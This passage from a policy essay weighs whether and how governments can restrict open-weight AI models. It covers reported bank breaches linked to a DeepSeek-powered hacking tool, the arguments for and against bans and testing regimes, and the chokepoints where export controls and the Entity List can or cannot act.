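There is also evidence of real attacks. The chairs describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Public reports say the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Like the one at Hugging Face, this is a single case, and the attacker might have succeeded with other software. It supports restricting weights only if the attacker used a downloaded copy of the model, since DeepSeek could have monitored use through its API.

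The banks' customers had no say in this. A developer that publishes weights gains users and prestige, and its users get a cheap model, but part of the risk falls on people who may never have heard of the developer or the model. Even a careful and honest developer has no mandate to accept that risk for them, which is probably the best reason for governments to be involved in decisions about the most dangerous models.

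Supporters of openness can reply that restrictions also affect people who were not consulted, such as patients whose hospital can't afford a closed model. Closed laboratories also impose risks on outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. These are fair points, but an unnecessary restriction is easier to correct than a dangerous release, because a government can lift a restriction but nobody can recall a released model. The difference would be smaller if restrictions lasted long enough for a few companies to gain a dominance that later governments could not undo.

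Some critics of a ban want rules that apply regardless of nationality. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models is a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests testing every model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and basing access to the American market on the results. A foreign developer could still publish a model that failed, and criminals could still download it. But a company that wants American customers would have a reason to run the tests before publishing, when it could still act on the results.

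### Where export controls can act

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or information go abroad or reach foreign nationals. Khawam argues that they can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A chokepoint is an unavoidable step that a government can regulate.

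A government has several ways to restrict a model before its weights are published. While one company holds the weights, the government can require a licence to send them abroad. It can restrict sales of the chips that foreign developers need for training. It can also try to control who uses a hosted model, as the United States did with Anthropic in June, although it is debatable whether using a model on an American server counts as an export.

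Controlling publication itself is harder. Anything posted openly online is available in every country, so requiring a licence to export weights means requiring one to publish them at all. According to another Just Security essay, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Licensing also raises a constitutional problem in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections anyway.

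An American rule of January 2025 controlled exports of some closed weights but exempted published ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this exemption. The exemption covered new releases as well as weights that were already public, so a developer could escape the control by giving the weights to everyone. It makes sense for weights that are already public, since a licence can't make them secret again. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule.

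Once a model's weights are published, people in many countries can share copies without involving an American exporter, and no licence rule can make owners outside the government's jurisdiction delete theirs. The government can still restrict the chips and cloud services used to run the model, but this works best against very large models such as K3 and poorly against models that fit on a single chip.

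Chinese models are also difficult to restrict because their weights come into the United States, and the main American trade blacklist, the Entity List, restricts only what companies may supply to the organisations on it. Zhipu is on the list, yet Hugging Face could still run its model GLM-5.2. To stop Americans from using such models, the government would need other powers, such as sanctions or rules for federal contractors. Those could restrict Airbnb or a cloud company, but not an attacker abroad who already has the weights.
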